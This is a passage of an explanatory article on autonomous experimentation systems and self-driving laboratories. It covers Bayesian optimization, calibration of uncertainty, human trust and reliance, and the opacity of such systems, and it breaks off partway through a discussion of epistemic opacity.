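# Human reliance on autonomous experimentation systems that cannot be fully inspected

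## What is an autonomous experimentation system, and what does it mean to rely on one?

An autonomous experimentation system picks experiments, has them run, and uses the results to pick the next ones. A system that uses robots to run physical experiments is usually called a self-driving laboratory. A series of experiments toward a stated goal is called a campaign. People start the campaign and read its outcome, but they may never review individual trials before they run, so they act on choices they did not make.

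Very different fields use the same arrangement. Materials researchers use it to find new compounds and better ways of making them. In *Autonomous closed-loop framework for reproducible perovskite solar cells*, software searches for useful molecules and a feedback loop then tunes the fabrication of the cells. In drug and protein research, each trial is a candidate compound or an altered protein. Chip makers tune process recipes to raise yield. Engineers already use statistically planned experiments for this, as IEEE's *Design for experiments* notes, and adaptive search suits it too. Website operators test variants of a page and send more visitors to whichever is doing better. Program search needs no laboratory. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes candidate programs and an automatic evaluator keeps the ones that score well. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards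 a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, write that the success of such searches depends on "bounded search spaces and reliable objectives", which people have to supply.

### One campaign, step by step

PoLARIS, a platform at North Carolina State University, shows how the loop runs. Junbin Li, Milad Abolhasani and colleagues published the work in *Nature Communications* in May 2026, and NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* gives a plainer account. (A separate polymer laboratory, the subject of the University of Chicago's *AI-powered robotic labs at UChicago, Argonne receive $20 million NSF grant*, has the same name.)

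The researchers began the campaign by setting a goal and limits. They wanted to make nanoplatelets, sheet-like crystals only billionths of a meter thick, from a lead-free family of materials called double perovskites. They chose the precursors (the starting chemicals) and decided to maximize photoluminescence, the light that the crystals give off after absorbing light. Within those limits, the platform could vary conditions such as the amount of each precursor, the temperature and the reaction time.

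Next, software picks a recipe. In most self-driving laboratories it does so by Bayesian optimization, which models the results so far, with uncertainty, and uses the model to choose the next trial. Other software then turns the recipe into commands for the equipment, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists as a separate stage of the cycle. PoLARIS runs the trial in a tiny flowing droplet that serves as the reaction vessel. Instruments measure the optical properties of the droplet's contents, and software interprets the signal as a score for the recipe. The score updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

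PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in a single 12-hour campaign. NC State says there are billions of possible recipes, so the platform made fewer than one in eight million of them. The university calls the winner "best-in-class", but its release gives no figure for the gain in brightness. The winner is the best of the 120 recipes. Any belief that few of the others would be better rests on the model's predictions, because nobody made those materials.

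### Fixed automation and adaptive choice

A laboratory can use robots without being autonomous. In ordinary laboratory automation, as *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes it, a scientist sets up a sequence of operations, the machine executes them, and the scientist analyses the results. The results of one run affect the next only if a person changes the setup. Biofoundries and cloud laboratories, which run biology experiments for others on automated equipment, are usually not autonomous either, because they carry out a human operator's instructions (*Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* makes this comparison).

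The word "autonomous" is sometimes used more broadly than in the definition above. AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL* applies it to the robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, including Big Kahuna, which mixes, heats, stirs and filters battery materials and lets researchers run 5 to 10 times more experiments than they could by hand. Setting up one experiment on Big Kahuna can take a scientist and an engineer weeks. AutoLabs, a set of language-model agents that the laboratory's researchers published in June 2026, shortens the setup by translating a scientist's request into instructions for the robot. AutoLabs is a language-model planner, but the scientist still decides what to try, so by that definition Big Kahuna and AutoLabs together are not yet an autonomous experimentation system.

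In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) judge a self-driving laboratory by the number of experiments it runs per unit of time, the information it gains from each one, and how efficiently it turns data into knowledge. Faster robots increase the number of experiments, while adaptive choice is meant to increase the information gained from each one by using earlier results to pick trials that seem likely to be the most informative or score the highest.

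### From field trials to robot scientists

Using one result to guide the next trial is a much older idea than the robots. Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates did their pioneering work on the design of experiments at Rothamsted, an agricultural station in England. In his overview of the subject's history, Klaus Hinkelmann lists its cornerstones as replication (repeating each treatment), randomization (assigning treatments by chance) and blocking (comparing plots that resemble one another). A field trial of this kind follows a fixed plan, in which the experimenter sows everything at once and waits for the harvest.

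Industrial chemists got their answers faster and had less reason to wait. In 1951 George Box, a statistician, and K. B. Wilson, a chemist, published what became response surface methods. The experimenter runs a small set of trials, fits an equation to the output, moves the settings in the direction the equation predicts will improve it, and runs another set there. Box later listed the paper's key ideas, beginning with "Investigation is a sequential learning process", and italicised the points where the method needed judgement and informed guesswork. In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, Box suggested that engineers accepted statistics only grudgingly because a "one-shot" plan took away flexibility they knew was essential.

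A chemist in the 1950s could already go round the loop by supplying by hand the parts Box italicised. In the robot scientists Adam and Eve, software did much of that work. Ross King and his colleagues at Aberystwyth University commissioned Adam at the end of 2005 to study yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contains certain enzymes but not which genes encode them. To find candidate genes, Adam's software searched the yeast genome for sequences similar to those of the same enzymes in other organisms. For each candidate, it worked out which nutrients should affect the growth of a strain lacking that gene. Robots then grew that strain and ordinary yeast with and without those nutrients, and the software analysed the growth curves.

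Adam produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them by its own analysis. Sparkes and colleagues, who built Adam, checked three of the 12 by hand and found evidence in the literature for another six. The remaining three are supported only by Adam's data. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by such cycles, and Eve the origin of the modern self-driving laboratory. He co-authored the papers on both machines, so this is an inventor's account.

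Eve is the more instructive machine because it has both fixed and adaptive modes. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues built it to find drugs for neglected tropical diseases, and described it in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (2015). They engineered some yeast strains to depend on a parasite's version of an enzyme and others to depend on the human version, then looked for compounds that slow the growth of the first but not the second. In library-screening mode, Eve tests compounds in a set order. In a second mode, it retests the hits. In a third, it fits a model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, and uses the model to choose the next batch.

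Eve's best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound that others had investigated against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. Separate enzyme tests supported this, with the parasite's enzyme about 1,000 times more sensitive to the compound than the human one. But the discovery came from the first two modes, in which Eve screened a library of about 1,600 approved drugs without adaptive choice. Williams and colleagues ran three physical rounds of 96 model-chosen compounds, but to assess the economics of adaptive choice they replayed the choices against results that Eve had already recorded for all 14,400 compounds of a second library. In one such replay, testing between a third and a half of the library was cheapest, after counting the cost of the hits that would be missed. This is reasonable evidence that adaptive choice saves money, though weaker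 than evidence from a campaign that had actually skipped the other compounds.

### Which steps a person may still hold

A person can keep or give up each step separately, and the machines described so far differ in which ones their users kept.

| | Goal and limits | Choice of the next trial | Execution | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratory automation | People | People, before the run | Robots | People |
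| Adam | People, who also supplied the model of yeast metabolism | Software | Robots; people restock strains and supplies | Software confirms or rejects each hypothesis; people recheck some |
| Eve, adaptive mode | People, who also engineer the assays | Software | Robots; people start some programs by hand | Software scores compounds and updates its predictions |
| PoLARIS | People | Software | Automated droplet reactor | Software scores each recipe; people and platform share the explanation |

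King's scale runs from 0, where AI is an ordinary calculating tool, to 5, where a system identifies important problems and pursues them without human intervention. PoLARIS, as NC State describes it, fits level 3 because it selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, while people set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries. The scale measures how much people intervene, not the quality of the work. King wants reliability reported separately because a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

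The goal column has the same entry in every row. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* distinguishes choosing the next experiment within a goal from deciding which problems deserve study, and applies this to self-driving laboratories in general. The newspaper also summarizes an August 2026 essay in *Science* by Abolhasani, who foresees scientists setting goals and interpreting evidence while the systems take on more of the experimental work.

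"Interpretation" covers two jobs, so that last division is less clear-cut than it sounds. Machines routinely do the first, turning a measurement into a score. The second is working out why the score came out as it did. NC State says PoLARIS also helped with the second by running experiments meant to reveal how reactive the precursors are and by what pathways the crystals form. Abolhasani says it "helped us understand why that recipe worked".

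Adam shows how the second job can go wrong even when the first goes right. Its software proposed that the yeast gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, and growth tests with 11 nutrients supported this. But the gene is also linked to a protein kinase that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not include control by kinases, so Adam could not consider this explanation, and it took people with a wider knowledge of yeast to see the problem. Sparkes and colleagues count Adam's conclusion as incorrect, though they allow that the gene may have both functions.

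### Trust, reliance and calibration

Research on how people work with machines had terms for this situation before self-driving laboratories existed. Much of that vocabulary goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on studies of autopilots, ships and industrial plants. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where there is uncertainty and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the system's output.

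Trust and reliance can differ, because reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence, available time and the effort of engaging the automation. An engineer may trust an optimizer but leave it off because setting it up takes longer than doing eight runs by hand. A student may doubt a suggested recipe but run it anyway because the reactor is available and the deadline is close. Someone who saw only their behavior would misjudge how much each of them trusts the system.

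Reliance also comes in degrees, as Lee and See acknowledge, though they mostly treat it as on or off for simplicity. People can rely on PoLARIS in at least two quite different ways. Letting it run the next recipe unreviewed risks a droplet and six minutes. NC State says the platform can also switch to manufacturing the winning material continuously, and someone who lets it do so based only on the campaign's results risks much more while relying on the same model and instruments.

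Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right or useful. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

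These definitions need some care when the output is a proposed experiment. Autonomous experimentation systems use some of their trials for exploration, choosing an experiment because its result is uncertain, even if the model predicts a worse result than the best so far. Eve's selection rule, for example, favored both compounds with high predicted activity and compounds whose predictions were very uncertain. A suggestion may therefore have been good even if the trial comes out badly, and a chemist who rejects every recipe that looks unpromising may be under-relying on the system while believing this is prudent. By contrast, a claim at the end of a campaign, such as that a recipe is the brightest or that a gene encodes a particular enzyme, can be judged by whether it is true.

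Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, treats an exact match as the ideal, with neither misuse nor disuse. Lee and See add two finer requirements. The first is resolution, which is how well differences in trust track differences in capability. A chemist who trusts a good optimizer and a poor one about equally has low resolution. The second is functional specificity, which means that trust attaches to particular parts of the system. A PoLARIS user might have good reason to trust the brightness measurements but much less reason to trust the model's predictions for mixtures unlike any it has tried, so a single level of trust in the whole system would be wrong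 for one or the other.

Calibration can also describe models. When King warns that purely neural systems cannot guarantee "calibrated uncertainty", he means that a model's uncertainty estimates may not match how often its predictions are wrong. If a model predicts a range for the brightness of each untried recipe with 90% confidence, about nine in ten of the measured values should fall inside their ranges. A person can have calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model, for instance by knowing from experience that its ranges are too narrow and widening them before acting. A user can also ignore accurate uncertainty estimates and treat every prediction as a fact.

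## How does the system decide what to try next?

Rutgers' *Chemical Data Science Lecture 12* (2026) describes a search for the best conditions for the Mitsunobu reaction, a common way of replacing the hydroxyl group of an alcohol with something else. The chemists could vary the temperature, the concentration and the amounts of two reagents, and choose among 6 azadicarboxylates, 12 phosphines and 5 solvents, which gave about 180,000 configurations. They used Bayesian optimization, which, according to Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), suits problems with up to about 20 variables, at most a few hundred trials and no known equation linking the settings to the result. Most self-driving laboratories face problems like this. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) puts a typical materials problem at 5 to 15 variables and estimates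 that researchers explore less than 0.1% of the possibilities.

In Bayesian optimization, a surrogate model predicts the result of each untried experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the two numbers into one score, and the system runs the experiment with the highest score.

### The surrogate model

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which is easiest to follow with one variable and one result. Suppose a chemist has run a reaction once, at 80 °C, and got a yield of 72%. What should she expect at 90 °C? The Gaussian process needs three settings to give an answer:

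- the prior mean μ, the yield to expect before any data (say 50%)
- the prior standard deviation σ, how far yields typically stray from that mean (say 20 points)
- the length scale ℓ, how far the temperature can move before one result tells you little about another (say 20 °C)

A formula called the kernel then turns distance into correlation. With a common kernel, two trials d degrees apart have the correlation

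r = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

and the forecast at the new temperature is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with

mean m = μ + r(y − μ) and standard deviation s = σ√(1 − r²)

where y is the yield already measured. At 90 °C, r is 0.88, so the forecast is 69.4% with a standard deviation of 9.4. At 120 °C, r is only 0.14, and the forecast is 53.0% with a standard deviation of 19.8, which is almost what the chemist assumed before she ran anything.

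With many results and many variables, the same idea takes the form that Frazier gives:

m(x) = μ + kᵀK⁻¹(y − μ)

s²(x) = σ² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here x is the candidate recipe and y is now the list of all measured results. The list k holds the covariance (correlation times σ²) between x and each past trial, and the table K holds the covariances among the past trials. The superscript T turns a column into a row, and −1 marks a matrix inverse. Inverting K stops two nearly identical trials from counting as two independent pieces of evidence. If the measurements are noisy, the software adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K so the predicted curve does not have to pass through every point.

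The measured results do not appear in the second formula. Once the settings are fixed, the stated uncertainty depends on where the past trials were, so even a very unexpected yield does not widen it. The results affect it only indirectly, when the software re-estimates the settings from the data, as most software does during a campaign. With few trials, that estimate can be far off. In the example above, with the same single measurement, a length scale of 10 °C instead of 20 °C would change the forecast for 90 °C from 69.4 with a standard deviation of 9.4 to 63.3 with a standard deviation of 15.9.

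*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) reviews many of the further problems that real materials create. Standard kernels assume that similar recipes give similar results to the same degree everywhere. Near a phase boundary, a small change in conditions can produce a different material, and the surrogate may smooth over the jump and understate its uncertainty there. A noise setting that is too small makes the surrogate fit random scatter as if it were a real pattern, while one that is too large can flatten a real peak.

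The prior mean matters too, because forecasts far from any data fall back to it. A high value makes unexplored regions look promising, while a low one keeps the search near points already tested. One group growing films of strontium titanate, a crystalline oxide, redrew the prior mean at random before each choice, between the worst and best results so far, to keep the search from getting stuck. They got good films after 44 growth runs. This shows the method can work, but we can't tell from this result alone how many runs a fixed mean would have needed.

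### Expected improvement

The chemists in the Mitsunobu search scored candidates by expected improvement, which is also the most common acquisition function. Jonas Močkus proposed it in 1975, and Donald Jones and colleagues popularized it in 1998. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. Suppose you have one run left, and afterwards you may keep whichever recipe has given the best result. If the new recipe beats the old best, you gain the difference. If it doesn't, you gain nothing, but you also lose nothing, because you still have the old recipe. You can't know the gain before the run, but you can average it over the surrogate's forecast:

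EI = (m − b)F(z) + s f(z), with z = (m − b)/s

In this formula, b is the best result so far, and m and s are the candidate's predicted mean and standard deviation. The value z is the number of standard deviations by which m exceeds b, and it is negative if m is below b. F(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below z, which here equals the predicted chance that the candidate beats b. The value f(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The first term multiplies the predicted gap, m − b, by the chance of beating b. The second term raises the score when s is larger, because the outcomes that beat b come from the upper part of the distribution.

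Suppose the best yield so far is 72%, and the system is choosing between two candidates. The surrogate predicts 74% for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 68% for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 10.

For A, z = 1, so EI = 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 ≈ 2.17.

For B, z = −0.4, so EI = −4 × 0.345 + 10 × 0.368 ≈ 2.30.

| Candidate | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 72% | Average gain if it does | Expected improvement |
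|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 2 | 84% | 2.6 points | 2.17 |
| B | 68% | 10 | 34% | 6.7 points | 2.30 |
| B, with its uncertainty halved | 68% | 5 | 21% | 2.8 points | 0.60 |

The system picks B. This may seem like a mistake to a chemist, since the system's own model predicts that B will do worse than both A and a recipe she already has. About two times in three, B will in fact fail to beat 72%. But B is still the better bet by the standard the system was given, because its successes, though less frequent, are large enough to make up for its failures.

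A sound suggestion can look wrong and usually fail, so one outcome is very weak evidence of whether the system is any good. Suppose the chemist suspects that the forecasts are worthless and that suggestions like B really succeed only 10% of the time. The chance of a failure is 90% if she is right and 66% if the forecast is right, so one failure should barely change her mind. Even if the 34% forecast is right, five failures in a row would happen about 12% of the time. Twenty in a row would happen less than once in 4,000 times, and by then she should stop trusting the forecasts. To judge the system, she needs the results of a series of suggestions and the forecast made for each.

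There are also good reasons to overrule B that are unrelated to the forecasts. The formula treats a yield of 71% and a yield of 5% as equally harmless, since both leave the old recipe in place. In its basic form, expected improvement doesn't account for a failed run that ruins a reactor or uses up the last of a rare precursor. Wakabayashi and Otsuka discuss versions that include the cost of a trial or the chance that it fails outright, but someone has to add those factors.

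Expected improvement also considers only the next trial. If the surrogate is right, it is the best rule when exactly one trial remains, but it gives no credit for what a trial would reveal about other recipes. It picks B because B itself might give a high result. Another acquisition function, the knowledge gradient, does credit that information. It also drops the assumption that the final answer must be a recipe somebody has tested. A system that uses it can finish by recommending the recipe with the highest predicted result, so a user should find out whether anyone has made that recipe.

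Another popular rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. If the multiple is one standard deviation, A scores 76 and B scores 78, so the system chooses B again. At half a standard deviation, A scores 75 and B scores 73, so it chooses A. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search for fast-growing carbon nanotubes that was guided by a rule of this type. The search varied three gases and the temperature, and found good conditions within about 100 experiments.

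People choose the multiple and can change it partway through. In *Driving school for self-driving labs*, Snapp and Brown (2023) draw on a two-year campaign of more than 25,000 experiments, during which they adjusted many settings as results came in. They list six decisions that matter most, including the range of recipes, the definition of the score, the surrogate and the acquisition function. Much of the system's apparent judgement is therefore the operators' judgement, applied through settings.

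### Does the uncertainty have to be right?

In the last row of the table, the surrogate's uncertainty about B is half what it was before. B's expected improvement drops from 2.30 to 0.60, and the system picks A instead, even though the chemistry hasn't changed. A much smaller drop in uncertainty would be enough, because the choice switches to A once B's standard deviation falls below about 9.6. Changing the length scale in the earlier example moved the standard deviation from 9.4 to 15.9, so a setting that looks arbitrary can easily produce a difference of this size.

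This is the basic argument for calibrated uncertainty. If the real spread around B's prediction is 10 but the surrogate estimates it as 5, the system will keep collecting small, safe gains and pass over the recipe with the larger expected gain. If the surrogate overstates its uncertainty, the system will use runs on risky recipes that are less promising than they look. Understated uncertainty may be hard to avoid. As *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) points out, a campaign tends to cluster its trials around the best result so far, and the surrogate can become overconfident in that region, where the system makes most of its decisions.

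In *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues (2023) tested whether better calibration gives better searches and found no simple answer. They ran Bayesian optimization on 128 artificial test functions and 6 tasks of tuning machine-learning models, using Gaussian processes and three other types of surrogate. Each run began with 10 random trials and continued with 90 chosen ones. They measured regret, which is the gap between the best result found and the best possible one, and summed it over all rounds. They also measured calibration error, the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, on 5,000 separate points.

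Higher calibration error went with higher regret, with a correlation of 0.28 on the artificial functions and 0.42 on the tuning tasks. Controlling for the type of surrogate changed these correlations to −0.06 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and −0.24. Most of the original pattern came from the Bayesian neural networks, which were both badly calibrated and bad at searching. With expected improvement on the artificial functions, these networks did worse than picking trials at random. The best surrogate on the tuning tasks was an ensemble of neural networks whose calibration error was more than twice that of the Gaussian process.

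Foldager and colleagues then multiplied each surrogate's standard deviation by a constant during the search, as in the last row of the table. Every surrogate started out somewhat overconfident, so inflating its uncertainty a little improved calibration, but it mostly did not improve the search. Regret rose quickly for nearly all surrogates as uncertainty grew, while shrinking the uncertainty did less harm and sometimes helped. Very large changes in either direction made the search behave more like random choice.

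I suspect overconfidence did so little harm because there were 90 rounds. A system that wrongly preferred A to B in one round had many more chances to find something better. A laboratory that can do only a dozen runs has less room for such errors, and none of these experiments involved a laboratory.

Foldager and colleagues also re-tested a remedy, the recalibration method from *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021). It leaves out each result in turn, trains the surrogate on the rest, compares the forecast with the left-out result, and uses these comparisons to correct the surrogate's stated uncertainty. Total regret rose for every surrogate, probably because there was too little data. Even a perfect model looks miscalibrated on a handful of points, and each extra decimal place of accuracy in the calibration estimate takes 100 times as many points.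 With a few dozen results, the method can easily adjust the uncertainty in the wrong direction.

Other groups have found gains from calibration. In *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023), recalibration reached a lower minimum on benchmark functions, or the same minimum in fewer steps. Kim, Zecchin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction*, report that their correction beats leading methods when the surrogate's assumptions are wrong, where one would expect it to help most. In *Bayesian Optimisation Using Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Uncertainty Calibration* (2026), adding calibration cut average regret by only 1.4%.

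A newer benchmark, *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026), compared 15 surrogates on 9 tasks that combine cheap, rough measurements with expensive, accurate ones. On every task, the better-calibrated surrogates tended to have higher regret, with correlations from −0.08 to −0.88. But the best-calibrated surrogates were the Gaussian processes, which did badly on most of the molecular tasks for other reasons. The comparison therefore mixes calibration with surrogate type, as Foldager's first one did, and doesn't show that calibration hurts.

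In the same benchmark, on a dataset of covalent organic frameworks (porous crystals), one surrogate reached a regret of 0.88 when it always chose the candidate with the best prediction, and 6.13 when its uncertainty guided the choice (lower is better). On two other chemistry tasks, a different way of exploring beat always choosing the best prediction for all eleven surrogates tested. In these replays of recorded data, exploration helped on some problems and wasted runs on others, and it is hard to tell in advance which kind a new campaign will be.

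Someone deciding whether to rely on a suggestion also needs the system's stated odds to be accurate. Low regret doesn't guarantee this, because a search can end well even if its odds were wrong throughout. A chemist who reads "34%" and decides on that basis whether to risk a scarce precursor needs the figure to be about right, and so does anyone who judges the system by comparing its forecasts with its results.

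### Other ways of choosing, and the records they leave

Bayesian optimization leaves a fairly complete record. For each trial, the software can store the data it had, the settings, the predictions and the scores, so that someone else can recompute the choice. However, operators may change settings during the campaign without logging it. The software also usually scores only a sample of the possible recipes because there are too many to score them all. Snapp and Brown note that even ten values per variable becomes unmanageable beyond about seven variables. If the sample is random, an exact replay needs the same random numbers.

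The recorded reason for picking B is a comparison of two scores, 2.30 and 2.17. The comparison involves no chemistry unless people built some into the surrogate model. Some methods explain each suggestion, and others adjust the scores using expert advice, but the basic method does neither.

Bandit allocation suits problems with a few options that can be tried repeatedly, such as versions of a web page. Each visitor is a real customer, so the aim is to do well over the whole test, whereas expected improvement counts only the best result found. Under Thompson sampling, a widely used rule from 1933, the software keeps a probability distribution for each version's click rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and shows the visitor the version with the highest draw. For example, if an old page has 50 clicks from 1,000 visitors and a new one has 4 from 100, the new page looks slightly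 worse, but its distribution is much wider, so it still often gets the highest draw. If its click rate stays low, visitors will see it less often. The record consists of the counts for each version and, if they were stored, the draws. The counts explain why most visitors now see one version, but which version a particular visitor sees depends on the random draws.

Evolutionary search scores a population of candidates, keeps the better ones, and makes new candidates by altering or combining those. FunSearch works this way. The search explores because the changes are partly random and because many versions of the method keep some weaker candidates for variety. In its simple form it has no surrogate, so there is no predicted score or stated uncertainty to check. It leaves a family tree with each candidate's parents and score, which is a good record of where a candidate came from but doesn't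 explain well why one change worked and another didn't. The two approaches can also be combined. Snapp and Brown mention genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary search, as one way to find the recipe with the highest acquisition score.

A language-model planner reads the goal and the results so far as text and writes out the next experiment. It can draw on what the model learned about chemistry in training, whereas a standard Gaussian process starts with little more than a kernel. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, compared the two on six sets of reactions, each with 768 to 5,684 experiments and a recorded result for every combination. The language models did better overall and spread their choices more widely. Gaussian processes were the right comparison, since *Large Language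 Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that beating random search proves little when strong optimizers already exist.

I would not read too much into one benchmark, however.

Recorded reaction data may have been part of a model's training text, in which case a replay would overstate the model's performance. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues recommend language models for choosing among many categories (which solvent, which ligand) on a tight budget. They recommend Bayesian optimization for continuous settings such as temperature, for several goals at once, and for unfamiliar chemistry.

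The planner's record is its input and output text. It can include a reason in ordinary chemical terms, for example that a bulkier phosphine should suppress a side reaction, and a chemist can check that claim against what she knows. But the model generates the reason the same way it generates the suggestion, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the stated reason produced the choice. If she asks how confident the planner is, the figure it returns is also generated text. She can't recompute it from a formula, as she could B's standard deviation of 10.

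## What can its users not inspect, and can relying on it still be justified?

A system is opaque to a user who cannot follow or survey the steps that led to its output. A chemist who recomputes candidate B's standard deviation of 10 has overcome one kind of opacity, but she may still not know why the surrogate predicts such a poor result for B. Whether she should act on the suggestion anyway depends partly on what she can't see. Access to the source code, for example, would help with some kinds of opacity but not others.

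### Where the opacity comes from

A Gaussian process forecasts the result of an untried recipe with an explicit formula, the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the amounts by which past results differed from that mean. In the earlier single-trial example, the result at 80 °C was 22 points above the prior mean and had a weight of 0.88, so it raised the forecast for 90 °C by 19.4 points, to 69.4%. After 100 trials, every candidate has 100 such weights, which come from inverting a table of 10,000 entries. Software can print them all, but the chemist would struggle to take them in. With one variable, she could draw the whole forecast as a curve and see why the software picked a point. With ten, she can only look at slices that hold eight or nine of the variables fixed.

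*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) borrows three terms from the philosopher John Zerilli. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible to the extent that people can work out what its parts mean, and fathomable to the extent that they can see straight away how it gets from inputs to outputs. By these definitions, a ten-variable Gaussian process is tractable and fairly intelligible but hard to fathom.

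Neural networks are harder to understand. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but a weight doesn't stand for a temperature or a solvent, and training produces the rule that turns inputs into outputs without anyone writing it. *AI for Biologists* (2026) points out that a chat model also cannot identify the source of an answer. If a planner built on one recommends a bulkier phosphine, its user can't tell whether the advice comes from a measurement, a textbook rule or no particular source.

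Proprietary software can be opaque because the vendor won't show it to the customer. The vendor's engineers may understand it well, and a contract could give the customer the same access, but access to a neural network's weights wouldn't make them meaningful. Even with ordinary code, access doesn't always bring transparency. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss Julian Newman's claim that well-designed software isn't opaque, since its modular structure lets people find and correct errors. They reply that good programming practice itself hides low-level detail from people who work at a higher level.

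A system can run too many experiments for a user to inspect them all, even if she understands every step and could check any one of them. Snapp and Brown's campaign included more than 25,000 experiments. Spending five minutes on each would take about 2,080 hours, or a full working year.

Some events leave no record. PoLARIS measures the optical properties of each droplet, so its data won't show anything that happens in the droplet without affecting the light, however open the software is. The best-known hidden event of this kind took place inside a computer chip.

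### Thompson's circuit

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) of the University of Sussex used evolutionary search to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose components and connections software can reset. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, a task many people thought impossible, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The search configured 100 of the chip's cells through a string of 1,800 bits. The circuit had no clock or outside components to time the tones with, and each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

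Each generation had 50 configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The computer carried the best configuration into the next generation and made the other 49 by mixing and mutating the bits of parents, favoring higher-ranked parents. The best configuration in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, with no human work.

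Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered by freezing them at constant values and leaving them frozen if the circuit worked as well as before. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. He suggested that they might influence their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, neither of which a diagram of the circuit would show.

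When he moved the best configuration to a different patch of the same chip, it lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked across the 10 °C range that the chip had gone through during the search, but its output began to flicker when he heated or cooled the chip beyond that.

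Thompson later helped analyze the circuit more thoroughly, and *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* reports the results. The input alternates between high and low, staying high for 500 microseconds at a time in the slow tone and 50 in the fast one. When it goes high, the circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and stays there until the input drops. Within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output is correct. So the output depends on how long the input was high, although the investigators could detect no activity in the circuit during that period. They monitored internal signals and power consumption, and built a detector for pulses too short to see otherwise. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges, but they couldn't confirm it.

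The analysis showed that the circuit is very unlikely to run well for days and then change its behavior, because every high period returns it to the same fixed state. A half-second test can't rule out that kind of failure. The investigators reached this conclusion without learning how the timing works.

So it was reasonable to rely on the circuit on that patch of silicon and within those 10 degrees. The scores gave no reason to rely on it anywhere else, because they didn't show what the performance depended on. Because the circuit was opaque, Thompson didn't know where it would stop working until he moved it or heated it. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell, who later evolved oscillator circuits, also found that even designs that kept to the rules often couldn't be analyzed.

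### Does justified reliance require following the steps?

Most later writers on opacity start from the definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she couldn't know them all. (His earlier book, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extending Ourselves*, traced opacity either to computations too fast to follow or to the lack of an explicit algorithm linking input to output.) Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people. He concludes that science has "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities" and that humans have to work out how to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

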